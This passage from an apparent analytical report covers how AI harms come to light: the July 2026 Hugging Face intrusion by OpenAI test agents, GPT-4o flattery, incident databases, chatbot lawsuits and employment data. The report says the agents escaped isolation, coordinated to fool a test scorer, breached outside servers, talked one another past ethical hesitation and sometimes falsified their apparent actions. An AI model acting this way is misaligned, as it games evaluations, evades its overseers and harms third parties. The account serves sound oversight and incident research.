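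The software around a model can also change how safely it behaves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports an experiment on how often a model breaks into computer systems it should leave alone during a cybersecurity test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran the model with ChatGPT's ordinary software and standing instructions. Test results for the bare model are therefore a poor guide to how the product behaves, and vice versa. A company that builds its own software around the same model cannot assume it will get the same protection.

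Developers know that such additions will raise a model's abilities, but they cannot easily foresee by how much, or who will make the additions. They can partly allow for this by testing the model with many more attempts than an ordinary user would pay for, and by assuming that later techniques will produce larger gains.

### New uses for an unchanged model

A model can also become riskier because people start using it for different things. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This change made flattery more dangerous, since overpraising a user's poem does little damage but flattering a user who is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine could do serious harm.

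OpenAI gave no figures to support this remark, and a company that has failed to test for some use has a reason to describe that use as new. This kind of use was not new. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed to find people confiding in it. OpenAI already tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health before releasing them.

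OpenAI seems to have been surprised by how many people wanted this advice and how quickly their number grew. Predicting that would have been hard, but the company had records of the conversations and could have counted how many people were asking for it. Developers who can see how people use their products can detect a new use by checking, even if they couldn't have predicted it.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

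The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal OpenAI test of cybersecurity skills and involved no public product, so it is not an example of a released system changing. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the company had left off several safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the model's full ability. The break-in does show what can happen when many agents interact, and OpenAI also deploys systems in which several agents work together.

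Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

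On 8 July an agent with an impossible task asked for help by leaving a message in a part of OpenAI's internal systems that other agents could read. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

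Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the findings, that the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task within four hours. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Many of them therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project, and about 700 agents joined it. METR concludes that their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

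Accounts of the motive differ somewhat. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported before METR's investigation that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI's August account also describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but adds that many agents carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. METR's team had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. In these records, the most common reason for joining was to learn about the scorer, though some agents wanted solutions to their own tasks. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that produced an agent's behaviour, so it is better to call the motive apparent.

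OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents also influenced one another's judgement. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part. A developer that tested each agent alone might have seen the first agent pause but not how another agent's message led it to continue. METR also found that the group reached some milestones no agent could have reached by itself.

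The investigation covered mainly 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier trouble during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The team delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the records the team evaluated, agents had falsified some of what they appeared to be doing, though all the examples it saw were small. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are still fairly reliable, because the team had the messages themselves.

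### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's two reports of August 2026 include a list of signs that came before the attack or soon after it.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not make the significance clear to those who led the response in July |
| 27 June | An alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
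| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity had put an internal service out of action, and some had gained an administrator's powers over it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began to stop the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July. The agents' access to its systems had grown between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to recognise what the agents had done. Counted from the first sightings in May, the delay was closer to eight weeks.

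OpenAI also had software that scanned the written reasoning of many of its agents for misconduct, but it was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result may partly reflect hindsight, because the company had by then studied the incident and improved its monitoring.

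Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone predicted an attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of cooperating agents, but people knew that agents sometimes leave their test environments to cheat. AISI had seen a model attempt something similar after a test went wrong, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's own staff had seen a message board. People had foreseen this type of event, and some had seen an early form of it without realising how serious it was.

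Like Deane's report on asbestos, the alert of 27 June is hard to judge fairly without knowing how many similar alerts were false alarms. The failure to tell the leaders of the response what the internal team saw in May is harder to excuse, because they had no chance to consider it.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and obstructed the state's investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports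 that the state is relying on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. California is seeking a court order against such practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation. These are the state's allegations and not findings by a court.

California also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", which is compatible with its main argument. If OpenAI knew that its agents sometimes took destructive actions to finish a task, it did not need to foresee this particular attack to know that it should watch them closely.

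In its public reply, OpenAI does not directly address the claim that the attack was foreseeable. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri called the problem "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" and said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In the longer statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

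The reply may help California as much as it helps OpenAI, because OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody foresaw the problem if every major laboratory has identified it. But a company can know about a type of accident, take reasonable precautions and still have one. OpenAI had isolated its agents from the internet and tested that isolation, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had discovered. The stronger part of California's argument concerns what OpenAI did after the first signs of escape.

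OpenAI's own documents differ slightly on whether it should have responded earlier. In its public summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". Only the first wording comes close to admitting a mistake. California and OpenAI also disagree about how the company found out. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in the technical report OpenAI says that its own monitoring detected the activity on 19 July and that it then contacted Hugging Face. Internal records could settle this if they are disclosed in the lawsuit.

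### From cases to rates

The GPT-4o episode showed that an ordinary update can unintentionally make a widely used model worse. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can organise themselves against their developer's wishes. Single cases like these are enough to show that such things can happen, but not how often they do.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the flattering version was one of them, one in five went badly enough for the company to withdraw it. But with so few updates, the underlying rate of withdrawals could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. The updates also differed from one another, and OpenAI has since changed its checks.

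California's figure of more than 80 losses of control has a different weakness. Nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. METR's investigation comes closer to providing a rate. The 1,200 agents on the message board were 6 per cent of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" would normally mean, and 2 per cent if it launched 60,000. Both percentages would apply only to agents with reduced safeguards and, often, impossible tasks, so they would be poor estimates for agents that book flights or answer customers' emails.

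Public cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days, and Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its servers. An update that made a chatbot slightly worse at explaining drug interactions might go unnoticed. METR has urged AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers examine the most serious incidents. Such logs would give researchers a better count of failures, but to calculate a failure rate, they would also need the number of tests and updates in which nothing went wrong.

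## Incident reports and population studies: how harm in use comes to be recognised

Without access to company records, the public depends on reports of harm. Someone has to notice that something went wrong, suspect that an AI system contributed, and tell somebody who keeps a record. Somebody else then has to realise that several records describe the same problem, and many harms never reach that stage.

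### From an event to a pattern

People notice sudden harm more easily than gradual harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun in 2025. Armed police handcuffed the student, and the system's mistake soon became clear. Someone who gradually stops checking a chatbot's answers, however, may notice nothing.

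Companies use software to detect faults, but it misses many of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for AI that generates text or images, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which should be easier for software to detect than a change in a user's mood or judgement.

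Even a victim who knows about the harm may not connect it with AI. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal and may not know that a model was involved. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which no applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

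People who do make the connection may be ashamed, or may not know whom to tell. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that by denying responsibility, an organisation can delay the information that regulators, courts and the public need. They sorted the published responses to thousands of incidents by type, but did not measure how much delay the denials caused. Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public.

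Mature high-risk industries also collect reports of near misses, events that could have done harm but did not. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for this. Without these early warnings, people are more likely to learn of a fault only after it has hurt someone.

Reports that do exist may be scattered among the developer, the company that built an app on its model, and the police. Record-keepers also disagree about whether to include near misses, and they haven't settled whether a fault that affects 10,000 people counts as one incident or 10,000.

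Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would appear in the database. Nobody knows the real fractions, but they clearly differ from one harm to another. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user who posts it online has a good chance of passing all six filters, while the bank's refusals would probably never be attributed to AI. Databases therefore hold a small and skewed sample of harms.

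### Two databases of incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles about incidents. Editors then check each article and group it with other reports of the same event. The AIID accepts alleged harms and near misses. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, it held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 84 per cent came from 123 named contributors, so the reading habits of a fairly small group affect what the database contains.

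The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated service called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It takes groups of related articles from a news-monitoring company and uses language models to sort them. It records an event that led to harm as an incident, and one that could plausibly have done so as a hazard. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

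The OECD's monitor is larger partly because software can scan more news than volunteers can, but it also counts some events more than once. It groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so if a newspaper reports an injury in March and the victim sues in June, the monitor may record two incidents. It also picks up articles about a type of harm in general rather than a particular event.

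Neither database is meant to be a complete count of harms. Both are useful for finding out what kinds of harm happen and for reading the details of a case, but it is a mistake to treat the number of entries as a measure of danger.

### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and what share of that harm gets reported. If reports double in a year while use triples, reports per use fall by a third. If journalists' growing interest also means that a larger share of harm gets reported, the true risk per use has fallen by more than a third.

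In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well news-based counts follow real events. They chose self-driving cars, which are not general-purpose AI, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and to state how many miles their cars have driven. Few other uses of AI have such complete records.

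From 2019 to early 2025, the AIID recorded at most four incidents involving self-driving vehicles in any month, while California's official records listed as many as 22 collisions in a month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month lag in the news raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

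In October 2023 one of the companies, Cruise, suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the official records dropped to almost nothing, but the AIID's count rose slightly over the following months because the story attracted so much press coverage.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the AIID. Its monthly count never exceeds four, so chance alone can change it considerably, and the database also includes events outside California and some that were not collisions. A weak correlation was therefore likely even if journalists had picked their stories without bias. But someone with only the AIID's figures could not have told when the roads were becoming safer.

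According to the mileage records, the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The AIID listed 39 incidents over that period, or about 1.7 per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat and the rate per mile seemed to fall, though the fall could be due to chance. Chatbot companies occasionally publish their total number of users, but seldom publish a measure of use as detailed as miles driven.

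Researchers can sometimes measure attention directly. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seemed to be pursuing a goal its user had not intended, or hiding what it was doing. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over those months, while posts discussing the subject grew 1.7-fold, so greater interest alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Greater use might explain much of it, because people may have been giving agents far more work by March than in October.

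### Correcting for late reports

Incident databases nearly always undercount recent months, because many of the reports have not yet arrived. Public health officials have the same problem with infectious diseases, and Abraham and colleagues borrowed their solution, nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come.

They counted the days between each past incident and its report. For self-driving vehicles the average was 170 days, but most reports came much sooner and a few took years. So they fitted a log-normal curve, which suits quantities that are usually small and occasionally very large. Their published parameters imply that half of all reports arrive within about 17 days, 59 per cent within 30 days and 82 per cent within six months.

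In its simplest form, the correction is a division:

estimated incidents = incidents reported so far ÷ share of reports expected by now

Suppose a database holds six incidents that happened 30 days ago. Only 59 per cent of the reports are expected to have arrived by now, so the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.59, or about ten. An analyst who skipped this correction might announce that incidents had fallen by 40 per cent when the number had not changed.

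The method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. If editors start processing reports faster, it will add incidents that do not exist. It estimates only the reports still to come, so it leaves out harms that nobody will ever report. Abraham and colleagues excluded records with a delay of more than five years, along with those whose dates made no sense, so the slowest cases did not affect the curve. Nowcasting can improve the count of a harm that people already recognise, but it cannot reveal a new one, because it scales up the reports already received and the estimate therefore stays at zero until the first report arrives, however long the expected delay.

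Abraham and colleagues also tried using software to classify types of incident as rare, spreading or under control, based on the corrected figures. For self-driving cars, the classifications based on the AIID matched those based on official records barely more often than expected by chance. They concluded that experts who know where and how people use a technology should make that judgement, with the statistics as one input.

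### Harm to children, and harm that builds up slowly

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. About 86 per cent came from the OECD's monitor and the rest from the AIID and a similar collection called AIAAIC. The incidents involve video recommendations, voice assistants and school security systems as well as chatbots.

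Two researchers labelled each incident with the main harm to the child and the failure that most directly led to it. In the largest group, 475 incidents, the main harm was to the child's dignity or to how others saw the child. Most of these involved sexual images or sexual exploitation, which together made up a third of all incidents in the collection. In 2023, for example, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so its maker could not have learned about the harm by surveying its users.

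Psychological harm came next with 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. A fault in the AI model itself was the main cause of only 196 of the 1,331 incidents, about 15 per cent. The researchers attributed 779 to how people had designed, deployed or supervised the product, and most of the others to deliberate misuse. They conclude that testing models is necessary but cannot anticipate most of the harm on record.

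That conclusion fits the evaluation gap, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. News stories rarely contain enough technical detail to rule out a fault in the model, and the researchers could choose only one main cause per incident. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement on causes was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and statisticians usually want more than 0.8 for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

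They also warn against using the figures to rank how common the harms are. The collection has four times as many incidents of sexualised images as of compulsive use, but a fake nude is a definite event that a parent can report to the police. Dependence on a chatbot grows in private over weeks or months. It may not involve any message that breaks a rule, and there may be no particular day on which a journalist could say the harm happened.

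In one case in the collection, a 14-year-old boy spent several months in an intense relationship with a character on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities, and died by suicide in 2024. The relationship became news because he died. A teenager who had the same kind of relationship and only drifted away from friends would probably not appear in any database. The collection also has no accounts from children themselves, because every incident comes from a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company.

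Few researchers in the technical field look for slow harms directly. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for work on threats to users' thinking and mental health, and found ten. None dealt with deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task. The search left out medical and psychological journals, where one would expect more of this work, but many of the people who design the models and the tests attend these AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers there prefer to study harms they can see in a single piece of text, such as an insult, rather than those that appear only over many conversations.

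### Chatbots and mental health

Concern about the possible effects of chatbots on mental health has grown from a single death to a set of lawsuits by state governments. The Character.AI case became public about two years after chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. In April 2025 another American teenager, Adam Raine, took his own life after allegedly discussing his plan at length with ChatGPT. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's damning year of legal battles exposes cost of moving fast* reports that his parents sued OpenAI for negligence and wrongful death. That September the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

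Such cases leave the cause uncertain, because despair may be what led the person to the chatbot. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have discussed suicide with a chatbot and later taken their own lives even if it had always replied well.

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that, in any given week, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, that was 1.2 million people a week. No outsider could have produced this estimate. It measures how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but not how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped.

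OpenAI also reported how often its models gave the replies it wanted in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of replies were poor until July 2025, and about 8 per cent by the end of the year. They combined these figures with estimates of chatbot use in the United States to work out how many conversations a year involved a user in this kind of distress, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also searched both incident databases for the same harm.

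| Measure, United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases behind the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a user in distress | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a poor reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of entries in the OECD's monitor overstates how much the problem grew. Entries rose almost tenfold, but most were duplicates, general articles or reports about the resulting lawsuits, and only three separate cases from 2025 remained after the researchers removed the repeats. They estimate that the number of poor replies rose by about two-thirds because many more people were using chatbots, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

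That estimate makes the large assumptions that OpenAI's figures apply to every company's chatbots, including companion apps, and that the 0.15 per cent from October 2025 applies to the whole of both years. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for its tests, so ordinary ones may have gone better. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave a probability of only 59 per cent to their conclusion that use had grown while the risk per conversation fell. They also counted replies rather than injuries, so the estimate does not show how often users ignored bad replies or whether good replies saved lives.

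Even so, the exercise shows how much a company's data can add. The databases contained a handful of deaths, while OpenAI's figures implied millions of conversations. But outsiders cannot check how OpenAI recognised signs of suicidal intent, and the company noted that small changes in how a rare event is measured can greatly change the result.

### The state lawsuits

In November 2025, after OpenAI published its figures, two legal organisations filed seven new lawsuits against the company in California on behalf of teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it put speed and growth ahead of safety and failed to warn users about self-harm,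 violence, cognitive decline and addiction, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults about ChatGPT's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped them plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Arizona also says ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends.

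"OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans," said Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding to safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

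In its defence, OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so to learn, find information, build skills or get things done, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Both statements could be true even if a small group were in serious trouble. If 1 per cent of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the others spent ten minutes, the average would be about 13 minutes. To answer the states' concern, OpenAI would need to publish figures for its heaviest and most vulnerable users.

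The number of lawsuits does not measure the harm either. The eight suits were a coordinated effort with shared lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that they contain long identical passages. They are closer to one accusation in eight courts than to eight separate investigations. The states' lawyers also have every reason to choose the worst conversations they can find, though those conversations are still good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote.

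The lawsuits may end before a court has weighed the evidence. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved the claims of nearly every state. Meta promised stronger protections for children, but such a settlement can change what a company does without establishing how much harm it caused.

### How many people a study would need

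A court could find that OpenAI misled its customers without deciding how many people ChatGPT had made ill. Estimating that number requires comparing users with similar non-users, and the comparison must include a very large number of people when the harm is already common among those who have never used a chatbot.

Suppose a harm strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year anyway, which is roughly the rate of suicide worldwide, and using AI raises this to 12. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (5 per cent significance). A standard formula gives the number of people they need in each group:

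n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without AI, 0.0001, and p₂ is the rate with it, 0.00012. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The first part comes to about 7.85, the part in square brackets to about 0.00022, and the last part to 0.0000000004. The study would therefore need about 4.3 million people in each group, followed for a year.

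The number is so large because the difference is small compared with the ordinary variation in rare events. A group of 4.3 million non-users would have about 430 cases, and the same number of users about 520. With 100,000 people in each group, we would expect 10 cases against 12, a difference nobody could tell from chance. But among a billion users, two extra cases per 100,000 would mean 20,000 more cases a year.

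A larger effect is much easier to find. If AI doubled the rate from 10 to 20 in 100,000, a study would need about 235,000 people in each group. Researchers can also start with people who have already suffered the harm and compare their chatbot use with that of similar people who have not. If half the population used chatbots, about 1,900 people in each group could reveal the same increase from 10 to 12 in 100,000. This design needs reliable records of who used what, which the companies or the families would have to supply.

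Even a very large study can be biased. If lonely people are more likely both to use chatbots and to become ill, users will be ill more often even if chatbots have no effect. A study of ten million people would measure this difference precisely, but the difference would still be misleading. Researchers can adjust for loneliness if they measured it beforehand, but a bias that raised the rate among users by a fifth would look just like the effect in the example. As chatbots spread into search engines and phones, it also becomes harder to find non-users who are otherwise similar to users.

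A new and distinctive harm is much easier to recognise. Suppose a condition normally strikes one person in ten million a year, and doctors find three cases in a year among a million users of one app. They would expect 0.1 cases by chance, and the probability of seeing three or more is about one in 6,500. The 1971 study that linked DES to a rare cancer had only eight patients.

Even then, a cluster could be a coincidence, because someone who looks at thousands of diseases and thousands of apps will find some striking clusters by chance. Doctors would need to see whether new cases kept appearing among the app's users, but that check might take months and a few hospitals instead of millions of volunteers.

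Most of the harms that people fear from chatbots, such as depression, delusions, self-harm and loneliness, existed long before AI, and a patient's symptoms seldom show what caused them. If chatbots caused a new mental illness, people would probably recognise it sooner than a modest increase in depression, even if the depression hurt far more people.

### Young people's jobs

AI's effect on employment is also hard to recognise in individual cases. Someone who applies for a job and hears nothing back cannot know whether the company gave the work to AI, hired a better candidate or cut its budget. Incident databases therefore help little, and economists have to look for the effect in population statistics. Three analyses from the second half of 2026 reached different findings.

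*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that in the United States, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A job is "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not an employer uses AI for them. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

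These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the American figure measures how many young people have jobs, while the main French one measures how many get new permanent contracts. Hiring can fall a long way before total employment changes noticeably. A company with 1,000 staff might normally hire 40 young people a year to replace those who leave. If it hires only 30, its youth hiring drops by 25 per cent and its workforce by 1 per cent. Accurate newspaper reports could give readers opposite impressions depending on which figure they used.

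The choice of comparison matters as much. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was holding it down. Suppose hiring falls by 20 per cent in exposed jobs and by 15 per cent in the others. Someone who looked only at the exposed jobs might blame AI for the whole 20 per cent, but comparing the two groups leaves at most about 5 points to attribute to AI. The American and French researchers also made such comparisons and still found a gap, so a general slump in hiring cannot easily explain their results.

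A fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI could still have other causes. When ChatGPT came out, interest rates were rising and many technology companies were about to lay off staff they had hired during the pandemic. That downturn hit software jobs hard, and those jobs are also highly exposed to AI. Researchers who compared exposed and unexposed jobs would therefore attribute some of those losses to AI unless they found a way to separate its effects from those of the downturn.

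The countries may also really differ. French employers find it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so they may respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which would show up first in new contracts. Canadian employers may have adopted AI more slowly, or for different work. To find out, economists would need to know which employers had started using AI, when, and for what tasks, and compare their hiring with that of similar employers that had not. Exposure scores cannot provide this information because they describe what AI could do in a job, not what employers have done with it.

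## Forecasts, surveys and company disclosures: how well harms and progress were anticipated

Employment statistics and incident reports describe what has happened. To judge how well people foresaw it, we also need dated records of what they expected. Some forecasters have kept such records about AI's progress, and American companies have to tell investors about AI risks that could hurt their business.

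### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, against what AI had achieved by October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected far too little progress, and so did the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months to come true would have done fairly well.

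| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
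| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most forecasters, but still had not expected a score as high as 97 per cent until 2030. The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

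Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd says he was unsure whether it would stay fast, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores on hard tests rise. When ability grows at a steady rate, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a later rise from 10 to 20 per cent, but he had expected the later rise to be from 10 to about 12 per cent.

These errors are less independent than they look, because a forecaster who underestimated the general trend would have got most of the table wrong. Todd himself made only five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his range, and the other two were much higher. He also chose which forecasts to discuss and scored them after a period of unusually fast progress, which makes the optimists look more accurate.

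Experts had underestimated AI progress before. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

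Some forecasts were accurate, so "almost everyone" is still too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills, fairly close on two other tests, and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. The respondents expected a higher score in 2025 than Todd expected a year later, perhaps because people who volunteer for such a survey follow AI closely, or because the two questions counted results differently.

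Few people who write about AI's future check their predictions. The annual State of AI Report is an exception. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Even this record is hard to interpret, because the forecasters grade themselves and because bold predictions are likely to miss more often than safe ones.

### How far informed people disagree

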